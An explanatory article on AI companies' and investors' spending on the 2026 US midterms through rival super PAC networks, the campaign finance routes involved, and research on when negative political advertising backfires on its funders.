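# When heavy industry spending against technology regulation backfires with voters

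## How industry money reaches voters

Companies that oppose a proposed rule usually start by lobbying the officials who would write it. The companies, their executives and their investors can also spend money on elections and advertising, hoping that voters, or politicians who fear voters, will stop the rule. This spending can succeed, change nothing, or backfire, meaning that it leaves the funders worse off than if they had not spent the money.

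Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI companies and investors financed two rival networks of political committees, one favouring light regulation of AI and the other favouring stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the industry and its leading figures gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of those elections. The Center, a watchdog that favours much tighter limits on political money, counts both networks as the industry's.

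### The legal routes

An American company that wants to reach voters about a rule can advertise for or against candidates, campaign on a ballot measure, or pay a nonprofit to advertise about the issue.

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress or president. A company may instead set up a political action committee, or PAC, and ask its shareholders, its executives and their families to contribute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), an individual may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. That is a tiny share of what a modern campaign spends.

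Larger sums are spent as independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance rules, defines these in *Making independent expenditures* as ads that expressly call for the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate and are made without consulting any candidate or party. The Supreme Court ruled in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) that the government may not cap this spending. The Court reasoned that an ad made without the candidate's involvement is worth less to the candidate and so is less likely to serve as a bribe.

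Corporations and unions still could not pay for such ads out of their own treasuries until Citizens United v. FEC (2010). The Court held that a company's independent spending, meaning spending not coordinated with a candidate, carries no risk of a corrupt bargain. The ban on direct corporate contributions to candidates remained in place.

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not contribute to one, and the ban on contractors is awkward for AI companies that sell to the government. A federal appeals court cleared the way for super PACs in SpeechNow.org v. FEC, which followed Citizens United. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, the government has no anti-corruption ground for limiting contributions to groups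 that only spend independently. Citizens United did not directly address the matter, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out, though people often credit or blame it for creating super PACs.

Ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a proposed law or policy, exist only in states and localities. The Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend money on them long before Citizens United, in First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978), largely because a vote on a law involves no candidate to corrupt. A company can therefore give directly to the committee campaigning for or against the measure, and state law determines what the committee must disclose. Ads against a ballot measure more or less have to be about the measure, whereas ads against a candidate can be about anything.

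Issue advertising is the least regulated route. It is usually run through a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which may advocate policies without limit and may also support or oppose candidates, as long as that is not its primary activity. Lawyers typically read that as less than half of its spending. The line between the two activities is unclear. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the pro-safeguards network, ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call and urge him to stand firm on AI. The ads did not tell anyone how to vote, so they need not count as political activity. The rules are stricter near an election, when a broadcast ad that refers to a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election, or 30 days of a primary, becomes an "electioneering communication" and its sponsor takes on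 reporting duties.

These nonprofits generally do not have to make their donors public. Election spending by groups that do not disclose their donors is called dark money.

### What the two AI networks want

Much of the dispute between the networks concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which few companies can build. Anthropic (2026), one of those companies, gives its Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, some of them in every major operating system and browser, and that it released the model only to a limited set of cyber defenders.

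A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject. Several states have passed AI laws while Congress has stalled, so a federal law that preempts them could leave AI companies with more rules than they have now or with hardly any, depending on what Congress replaces the state laws with.

Drafts of both kinds of bargain have circulated. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators later worked on a stricter draft, which would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let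 Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Leading the Future, the network that wants light rules, launched in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calls it the first big AI super PAC. A handful of people supply nearly all of its disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, have given $25 million each, according to the donor list in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna have given another $25 million between them. The lead super PAC has reported raising $75.1 million in all. Smaller backers include the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. OpenAI is not on the list. The Brockmans give as individuals, and the company says it is staying out of the midterms.

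In its launch release, published in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network promised to support "pro-innovation" candidates in both parties and oppose policies that unduly constrain or delay AI development. Its organisers copied the design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and the two share a strategist. Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A fourth, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favour data centres in mid-October 2026. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads in favour of federal rather than state regulation, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at its launch.

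Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed to counter Leading the Future a few months after that group started. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Its parent body is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by its own count by the end of June 2026.

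Anthropic is the largest known donor, with $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Neither gift may be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. Anthropic (2026) did not mention this limit when it announced the first gift, and several news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the limit in April, after the publication asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that the confusion had probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future without having to spend as much.

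The limit's practical effect is harder to judge. Anthropic's money cannot buy an ad that tells people to vote for someone, but it could buy one like the Gottheimer ad. If a nonprofit must keep political work under half of its spending, each dollar it spends on education lets it spend up to a dollar from other donors on elections, though the tax authorities might insist on a lower ceiling. Anthropic's staff have also given directly to the super PACs, where no such limit applies. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a little over $2 million from five employees. It is therefore fair to call the network "Anthropic-backed", but wrong to say that Anthropic paid for any ad that asks for a vote.

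When Anthropic described in February whom Public First Action would work with, it named four priorities: transparency from frontier AI companies about how they manage risks, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July it was also calling for governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Critics suspect the company of promoting rules that suit its business. Anthropic answers that such rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency regulation should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Either way, a voter who distrusts AI companies has some reason to distrust both networks.

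The two sides are closer on preemption than their attacks on each other suggest. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, asked for a "broad, national, consistent framework" in an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), and denied that the group opposes state laws as such. He pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. The group supports the final version, which followed Governor Kathy Hochul's push for legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" once Washington had a comprehensive approach. Public First has fought attempts at preemption so far because it thinks the federal rules offered in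 return are too weak. The two sides still disagree about how strong a national standard must be before it replaces state laws.

NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Meta also funds separate super PACs in Texas and California. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, announced plans to spend $100 million to support the administration's AI agenda.

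### What voters can learn before they vote

Voters can find out who is paying from two official sources. *Campaign Finance Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) calls these disclosure, the periodic reports that groups file with the FEC, and the disclaimer, the statement in an ad that names who paid for it. The FEC's sample disclaimer begins "Paid for by the Court Jesters Union PAC", followed by a web address and a statement that no candidate authorised the ad. On television and radio, a representative of the payer must also state, in the FEC's wording, that the payer "is responsible for the content of this advertising".

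The payer, though, is the committee. Federal rules do not make a super PAC read out its donors, so one viewer learns that Think Big paid for an ad and another that Defending Our Values PAC did. Neither name mentions AI, and nor do American Mission or Jobs and Democracy PAC. A viewer who wants to know more has to look the committee up. (Whether the answer would change anyone's vote is something researchers have tested by experiment.)

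Voters can look up who funded a group only after it has reported its donors. Groups must report large independent expenditures soon after making them, but they report donors' names on a slower schedule. By early April 2026, the three Public First super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million in election spending but only one contribution, of $50,000. Texas and North Carolina, where they had spent heavily, had already held their primaries.

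Voters sometimes never learn the original donors' names. A super PAC must list its donors, but if a donor is a nonprofit, the list shows only the nonprofit. A nonprofit that buys independent expenditures itself must identify people who gave more than $200 to further them, but this requirement may not cover gifts to its general work. Routing money through nonprofits is also common well beyond AI. At least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs in the 2026 midterms came from a nonprofit only weeks old, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). In *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme*, the watchdog CREW similarly alleges that an obscure nonprofit served as a front for the real source of millions of dollars in an Alaska Senate race.

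Public First Action campaigns for transparency, but its super PACs were less transparent about their donors than those of the other AI network, Leading the Future, at least in the spring of 2026. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors whom it would not name, and who could not have been Anthropic, given the limit on Anthropic's gift. Leading the Future named all of its super PACs' donors, but its record also has gaps. Build American AI keeps its donors private, and Perplexity, a government contractor, gave its $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

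Leading the Future is also less open about where its money goes. Think Big and American Mission have paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for everything from ad production to consulting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's reporting. As a result, the public filings do not show which firms did the work. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about the practice in May 2026. Leading the Future says the practice is legal, and as of late October the FEC did not have enough commissioners to rule on the complaint.

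## What counts as a campaign backfiring

Two weeks after the November 2026 midterms, *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, in In These Times, listed candidates who had taken technology money and lost. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, who wrote it, work for Make the Road Action, a group that had canvassed against the industry's influence. Their list cannot show that the money backfired, because that would require comparing these results with what would have happened without the money, which no one can observe.

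To tell whether a campaign left its funder worse off, researchers have to compare the result with what would have happened without the spending. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

The price of the ads does not count as harm here, because otherwise every ineffective campaign would be a backfire. It also doesn't matter whether the funder could have spent the money better, since the comparison is with running no campaign.

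### Losing, waste, dislike and bad press

A campaign backfires when its funder's side does worse than it would have done without the spending, though people often use the term for campaigns that merely lost. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio in 2026 although the crypto industry had spent more than $64 million against him and for his opponent. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, rightly calls this a devastating defeat for the industry's super PACs, but the defeat alone doesn't show that the spending backfired. If the spending cut Brown's winning margin from six points to three, the ads worked, though not well enough, but if it raised his margin from one point to three, it backfired. The election result would be the same in both cases. A campaign can also backfire when the funder's candidate wins, if the candidate would have won by more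 without the help.

Campaign spending is wasted when it has no effect. In September 2012, the Republican super PAC American Crossroads spent $64,000 attacking Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator from Missouri. Her opponent had wrecked his campaign the month before with a remark about rape, and the race was never in doubt after that, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Why American Crossroads’ millions weren’t enough on Election Day* (2012). The ads probably didn't hurt McCaskill, but there is no sign that they helped her either.

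Voters may also dislike an industry for reasons unrelated to its ads. Llerena and Oshiro cite a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in their vote for Congress, and they blame the defeats of two Pennsylvania Republicans partly on those candidates' support for data centres and AI. If they are right, voters punished the candidates for their position and might have done so without any industry spending. Dislike of an industry is evidence of a backfire only if the campaign increased it or made it affect people's votes more.

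Bad press should count as backfiring only when it moves votes or money against the funder. A hostile article does the funder no harm if it reaches only people who had already made up their minds, but it can do a lot of harm if it brings an obscure opponent publicity and donations.

### The arithmetic of a two-candidate race

Suppose an industry group pays for an ad that attacks one of two candidates. Persuasion is the drop in support the ad causes for the candidate it attacks. Backlash is the drop it causes for the other candidate, perhaps because some viewers find the attack unfair and blame the side it helps. The political scientists Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov define the ad's net effect as persuasion minus backlash.

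A campaign can also stir up the other side. Counter-mobilisation means the donations, volunteers, news coverage and rival spending that it provokes there. Converted into votes, this comes off the total as well:

**net effect = persuasion − backlash − counter-mobilisation**

The campaign backfires on the vote when the net effect is below zero.

Suppose 60,000 voters in a district see an attack ad. The target loses 2% of these viewers, or 1,200 votes, and the candidate the ad was meant to help loses 1%, or 600 votes. Assume for now that all these people stay home rather than switch sides. The margin then moves 600 votes in the funder's favor. But the attack also angers the target's supporters, whose donations pay for ads that win the target 900 votes from people who would not otherwise have voted. The funder ends up 300 votes worse off than if it had not run the ad.

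Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result:

| Case | Persuasion | Backlash | Counter-mobilisation | Net effect for the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,200 | 600 | 900 | −300 |
| 3 in 100 viewers abandon the target | 1,800 | 600 | 900 | +300 |
| No viewers abandon the beneficiary | 1,200 | 0 | 900 | +300 |
| Donations win the target only 300 votes | 1,200 | 600 | 300 | +300 |
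| All 100,000 voters see the ad | 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 | +100 |
| 3 in 100 viewers abandon the beneficiary, and nobody donates | 1,200 | 1,800 | 0 | −600 |

With the other numbers held fixed, the funder breaks even if any one of these is true: the target loses the votes of 2.5 in 100 viewers, the beneficiary loses the votes of only 0.5 in 100, the donations win 600 votes, or 90,000 people see the ad.

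A larger audience keeps the campaign from backfiring only if the donations stay the same. If they grow in proportion to the audience, showing the ad to everyone provokes counter-mobilisation worth 1,500 votes, leaving the funder with a net loss of 500. Where backlash exceeds persuasion, as in the last row, the ad loses votes even without the donations, and each extra viewer adds to the loss.

The result also depends on whether lost voters switch candidates or stay home. A voter who switches to the other candidate moves the margin by two votes, while one who stays home moves it by one. If everyone who abandons a candidate in the original example switches, the ad gains the funder 1,200 votes instead of 600, and the campaign has a net gain of 300.

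### How much counter-mobilisation to expect

*Small Campaign Donors* (Bouton, Cagé and colleagues, 2022) uses federal records of 340 million contributions to study how television ads affect donations. It compares neighbouring counties in different media markets. A television market usually spans many counties, and a county on its edge holds on average about 5% of the market's population, so campaigns do not decide how many ads to buy with that county in mind. Neighbouring counties can therefore see very different numbers of ads for reasons that have little to do with either county.

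In congressional races from 2012 to 2020, an extra 1,000 Democratic ads raised the number of people giving to Democrats by about 4%. An extra 1,000 Republican ads did not, on average, prompt more people to give to Democrats. The estimate was a 1.8% fall in the number of Democratic donors, which could be chance, and the margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 1.5%. The donations brought in by Democrats' television ads came to only 4.5% of what those ads cost.

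However, comparing neighbouring counties can miss a national reaction. If an attack becomes national news and people all over the country donate, giving rises in both counties. National reactions do seem to matter among small donors, whom Bouton and colleagues define as people giving no more than $200 to any one committee in a two-year cycle. Small Democratic donors often sent money outside their own districts to prominent contests, including those against a "nemesis" of the party, such as Amy McGrath's 2020 challenge to Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate. An AI billionaire might serve as a nemesis too, but the study covers candidates and does not test that.

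Rival spending can be much larger than anything small donors provide. Public First Action's organisers told Axios that their $80 million reflected a growing backlash against pro-AI super PACs' attacks on candidates who favour regulation. When Anthropic announced its first $20 million for the group, it complained of the "vast resources" that had gone to opposing organisations. Both had reasons to describe the money as a response, and Anthropic wanted to influence AI policy anyway. Money counts as counter-mobilisation only if it would not have been given without Leading the Future's campaign. That is probably true of a good part of the money, since Public First formed to oppose Leading the Future, but nobody has a reliable figure. Estimating the effect on votes is harder still, because Anthropic's gifts may not be used to influence elections.

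### Why wins and losses mislead

In House elections the candidate who spends more wins over 90% of the time, according to LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*. The spending may not be why they win. The economist Steven Levitt pointed out in a 1994 paper that strong challengers would attract both votes and money even if campaign spending had no effect. LegBranch also notes that spending rises as races get closer. A funder's side is quite likely to lose a close race, so spending can look less effective than it is.

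Groups spend on particular kinds of races, so the results of those races do not show what the money caused. This is called the selection problem. A group that backs safe incumbents will look powerful, and one that enters difficult races may look ineffective, even if their ads are equally good.

The 2026 record of the crypto and AI super PACs shows both distortions. White, in *Election results*, found that they got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they spent money in primaries. In the general election, the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Their results could have worsened without their ads getting any worse, because $92.4 million of the $112 million in general election spending went to sixteen races that forecasters rated as toss-ups or only leaning to one party.

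Backing safe candidates, on the other hand, can produce an impressive win record for little money. White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which the super PACs put fairly small sums behind near-certain winners to gain their loyalty and improve the win rate. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024 for whom forecasts were available. Of these, 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning, and another five or so had at least a 75% chance. Even if its endorsements had no influence, the group could have expected at least 28 wins.

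Counting dollars instead of races does not solve the problem, because one expensive race can dominate the total. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races in 2026, about six-sevenths of it in Ohio. Sunlight Foundation's *Outside spenders’ return on investment* (2012) also used dollars, scoring groups by the share of their general election money spent on races that ended the way they wanted. American Crossroads, which had been very successful in 2010, scored 1.29%. It had put about $91 million of its $104 million into the presidential race, so Barack Obama's re-election decided most of its score.

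Jonathan Collegio, the group's spokesman, answered that Obama's campaign had outspent Mitt Romney's on television by $30 million in Ohio alone, and that outside groups had "kept the race close". Collegio was not neutral, and he gave no estimate of how the vote would have gone without the ads. But he was right to compare the result with what would have happened without them, a comparison the 1.29% figure leaves out.

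Funders can also distort the record by pulling back from races where they expect their support to backfire. According to In These Times, Leading the Future cut back its spending weeks before the midterms out of concern that its support would hurt candidates. If that concern was justified, any count of results omits the races where its money would have done the most harm.

### Evidence for and against a backfire

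The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign who sees a message. *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout* reports one such experiment in two real campaigns for local office. The researchers sent supporters of each candidate's party either a positive letter about the candidate or a negative one about the opponent, then tracked donations and turnout. The negative letters sometimes worked better, though neither kind always increased support. Because the letters went only to the sender's own side, the experiment could not detect backlash among everyone else.

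Television ads are hard to randomise in a real election, and the county comparison is a reasonable substitute. Bouton and colleagues also used it to study votes. In congressional races, a lead of 1,000 ads widened a party's margin by 0.55 percentage points on average. In presidential races the figure was only 0.06 points, and the effect was statistically significant in just one of the three elections. So airing more ads does seem to help a party in congressional races, which is a reason to doubt that backfire is the usual result. But the average covers ads from candidates, parties and outside groups, and ads paid for by industry could do worse than the rest.

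Levitt dealt with selection in another way, by comparing House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' talent and the district's character stay roughly the same between contests, so he could compare changes in spending with changes in the vote. He found that spending had a very small effect, for incumbents and challengers alike. Other changes between the elections, such as a scandal, can still distort the result, and candidates who run again after losing may be unusual.

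Polls taken before and after an ad campaign are useful if the questions stay the same, and better if the pollster also surveys similar places where the ads did not run. They mostly detect large effects, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points on each candidate's share and roughly twice that on the gap between them. In the invented example, the backfire is 300 votes among 100,000 voters, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

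A target's claim that an attack backfired is weak evidence, because making that claim is also a good way to raise money. Claims by the target's allies are not much better. In New York's 2026 House primary, Public First's poll put Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future was attacking, in first place with 20%, and Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, credited the attack ads. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Leading the Future's own polling had Bores on 11%. Even an accurate 20% would not show how Bores would have done without the ads. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First, after the general election, calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That claim also comes from a rival, and it is based on a tally of wins and losses, which does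 not show how the candidates would have done without the industry's spending.

### Four outcomes to measure

The arithmetic above is about votes, but an industry fighting a rule also cares about what the public thinks of the rule, how people see the industry, and how lawmakers behave afterwards. Its campaign may help with one of these and backfire on another.

Bores lost the New York primary, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported no sign that future candidates would avoid AI safety positions. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

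Some funders care more about how lawmakers behave than about any single seat. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, boasted in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". A threat like that can influence hundreds of lawmakers who never face an attack ad, if they believe it. White argues that Brown's victory gives lawmakers much less reason to fear Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network. If so, the Ohio campaign may have backfired in its effect on lawmakers' behavior, even if the ads took votes away from Brown. How the next Congress treats crypto bills will be a better test of that than the Ohio result.

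Opinion on the rule has to be measured separately, since an attack ad may never mention the rule. One of the AI groups, Alliance for a Better Future, did raise regulation in Kansas, where it supported Senator Roger Marshall. In its ad, the group promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Marshall lost, and White joked that Kansans were not buying it. But the group and its allies had spent only $81,000 on the race, and a vote for or against Marshall was not a vote on AI rules. A survey that asked Kansans about regulation before and after they saw the ad would be better evidence of its effect on their opinions.

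An ad can hurt the industry's reputation even when it helps defeat a candidate. Viewers might turn against the candidate over a charge unrelated to AI and only later learn that AI investors had paid for the ad. The public would then be less inclined to trust the funder the next time it argued about a regulation.

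## Whom negative ads help and hurt

In the invented example, the attack ad stopped 2% of the people who saw it from voting for its target. Real ads usually sway a much smaller share of viewers close to a general election, but ads about ballot measures or little-known candidates can sway 2% or more.

### How far ads move voters

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they took a new national sample and showed some people one or two campaign ads and others a car insurance ad. They then asked everyone what they thought of the candidates and how they planned to vote.

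The average ad moved people's opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction, though that shift could be due to chance. Attack ads did about as well as ads promoting a candidate, and super PAC ads did no better than the candidates' own ads.

The control group saw only a car insurance ad, so these experiments compare seeing a political ad with seeing none, which is the right comparison for detecting a backfire. But they add one ad to a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, so they can't measure the effect of a whole campaign. The researchers also tracked opinion only of the candidate each ad was about, so they could have missed harm to the side that ran an attack.

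Single experiments of this size are noisy. The largest effect in the intended direction was 0.43 points, almost nine times the average, according to *Errata*, an undated list of corrections that don't change the paper's conclusions. Another experiment found an effect of nearly half a point in the opposite direction. If a journal had published only the first result, political ads would look powerful.

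Campaigns run similar tests themselves and mostly keep the results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every test of a candidate ad that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the set is complete, nobody could leave out unfavorable results. The average ad gained its side 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

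Swayable took these measurements right after people watched the ads. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects when ads are broadcast, partly because viewers forget. They also tested whether features such as tone, emotion, the messenger and the use of facts predict which ads work. A feature that helped in one set of races often failed to help in another, and negative ads were not reliably more or less effective than positive ones.

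The archive also allows a rough estimate of how often an ad loses votes for its own side. The standard deviation of the effects across ads was about half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one ad in twenty lost votes for its own side in 2018, and fewer than one in a hundred did in 2020. The same calculation for the 2016 experiments suggests that about a third of the ads lost votes for their own side, although the data were also consistent with all 49 ads having the same effect. Neither set of experiments separates out ads paid for by an industry.

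Field experiments, in which researchers randomise the messages of a real campaign, usually find even smaller effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field studies with nine new ones. Most tested mail, phone calls or visits to voters' homes. In the last two months before a general election, the earlier studies showed an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.29 points to a gain of 0.55. The nine new studies, which all tested doorstep conversations, also averaged zero.

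The effects of messages sent earlier in the year often wore off. In one experiment, television ads shifted support by 5.4 points immediately, but the effect was gone when researchers measured again later. In a general election, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the vote.

Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain most of this. By the autumn, voters in a general election know which candidate belongs to their party, and few will switch because of something they learn from an ad. Primaries and ballot measures have no party label beside each choice, so a message is more likely to persuade voters. The average effect was 3.2 points for ballot measures and 4.5 for primaries.

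The primary estimate rests on seven results and its margin of error runs from −1.4 to 10.4 points, so it is weaker evidence than the paper's confident wording suggests. The ballot measure estimate is more precise, but 12 of its 23 results come from one study of mailings, and none of the 23 covers television ads, on which industries spend much of their money.

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) fills part of that gap with data on more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. Like Bouton and colleagues, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, and they also followed the same places over time. Each airing of an ad moved the vote two to four times as much in races for the House, the Senate and governor as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for state offices such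 as attorney general and treasurer.

Voters know less about candidates for lower offices and hold weaker opinions of them, so new information affects them more. The ads seem to work by changing people's minds, since Sides and colleagues found no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out. Hewitt and colleagues take a price of about $200 per net vote from this research. At that price, $1 million of television would gain about 5,000 net votes, which is a lot in a close House race but very little in a presidential race.

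An industry trying to influence a rule can therefore expect its ads to have more effect in a primary or a race for a minor office than in a high-profile general election. The television study did not include state legislators, who write state AI laws, but most of them are no better known than a state treasurer.

### What an attack does to the attacker

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 294 findings from 111 studies, including experiments, surveys and analyses of election results. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner also asked about 275 scholars for unpublished work, because researchers often don't publish disappointing results.

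Of the 40 findings on how people feel about the attacker, 33 show feelings getting worse. That count includes drops of any size, some of which are small enough to be chance. Attacks also tend to make people like the target less, as intended, and 22 of 31 findings show this effect.

Lau and colleagues compared effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings normally differ. They gave larger studies more weight and corrected for imprecise survey questions. After those adjustments, an attack had small effects, lowering liking for the attacker by 0.21 standard deviations and liking for the target by 0.14.

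The two averages come from partly different studies, with different ads and different voters, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that attackers come off worse. Only ten studies measured the net effect directly. Three found a net benefit to the attacker, one found a very large net loss, and six found almost no difference. The average was a slight net loss, with a margin of error far too wide to show whether attacking helps or hurts the attacker overall.

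The paper is inconsistent about whether attacks hurt attackers more than targets. Its results section warns against concluding that they do, yet its closing discussion states that attacks usually "bring evaluations of the attackers down even more". Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* also makes the stronger claim, but the ten studies support only the warning in the results section.

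The evidence on votes is clearer. Only 12 of 43 findings favoured the attacker. Most effects were small, and the adjusted average was close to zero. People can think a little less of a candidate and still vote for them, especially if the alternative belongs to the other party. Attacks were somewhat easier to remember than positive messages, but that did not win the attackers more votes.

All of these findings compare negative campaigning with positive, neutral or less negative campaigning. They help a funder decide whether to attack or praise, but not whether to advertise at all, so they cannot by themselves show that advertising backfires. The studies also all predate Citizens United, so few could have examined anything like a modern super PAC.

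### Why a third candidate can gain

Many primaries have more than two serious candidates, which changes who benefits from an attack. Suppose candidate B attacks candidate A, and the attack drives away ten of A's supporters and six of B's own. In a two-candidate race, those voters can only switch to the other candidate or stay home. If there is a candidate C, C is a better option for all 16, because the attack made A and B look worse but not C.

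Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023), in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, tested this in the 2015 mayoral election in Cava de' Tirreni, an Italian town of about 55,000 people. One of the two main challengers, Armando Lamberti, agreed to let them randomise his canvassing. His volunteers promoted his ideas in 18 voting precincts, criticised the incumbent for waste, debt and high taxes in another 18, and did nothing in 19. The other main challenger took no part in the experiment.

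That other challenger's vote share was 3.7 percentage points higher in precincts where voters heard the attack than in those where they heard the positive message, a relative gain of about 13%. Only about 3% of 1,000 simulated random reassignments of the precincts produced a gain that large. The challenger's share in the attack precincts was also more than three points higher than in precincts without canvassing, so the attack itself seems to have caused the gain.

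The third candidate's extra votes did not clearly come from the attacker or the target. Lamberti's share was 0.8 points lower and the incumbent's 0.4 points lower, but both differences could be chance, and together they account for only a third of the gain. The rest presumably came from minor candidates, which the theory does not predict. The experiment is good evidence that a bystander can gain, but with 36 precincts in the comparison, it does little to show whose votes the bystander takes.

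Lamberti finished a distant third, so another possible explanation is that voters he had turned against the incumbent backed the challenger with a better chance of winning.

To remove that possibility, Galasso and colleagues invented a town and recruited 2,971 Italians to vote online in its election. The candidates were actors playing married men in their forties with no party. In half of the experiment, an incumbent faced one challenger. The other half added a third candidate, and respondents learned that all three had similar chances. The incumbent and the third candidate always gave a positive speech. The challenger gave a positive speech, a calm attack on the incumbent, or the same attack while shouting and pounding the table.

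| Race and challenger's message | Challenger | Incumbent | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, positive | 29.4% | 34.7% | 35.9% |
| Three candidates, calm attack | 17.0% | 30.0% | 53.0% |
| Three candidates, aggressive attack | 14.9% | 30.7% | 54.4% |
| Two candidates, positive | 54% | 46% | – |
| Two candidates, calm attack | 46% | 54% | – |
| Two candidates, aggressive attack | 32.5% | 67.5% | – |

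In a three-candidate race, a calm attack raised the third candidate's support by 17 points, mostly at the attacker's expense. The incumbent's drop in support could be due to chance. In a two-candidate race, the attack helped its target, and respondents also thought the attacker would make a worse mayor and was more extreme in his politics.

Swings this large are unlikely in a real election, because the respondents had no party loyalties, had never heard of the candidates, and had to choose someone. The challenger lost 12 points by attacking in the invented town but less than one in the real town. The third candidate gained in both, so the direction of that effect is more believable than its size.

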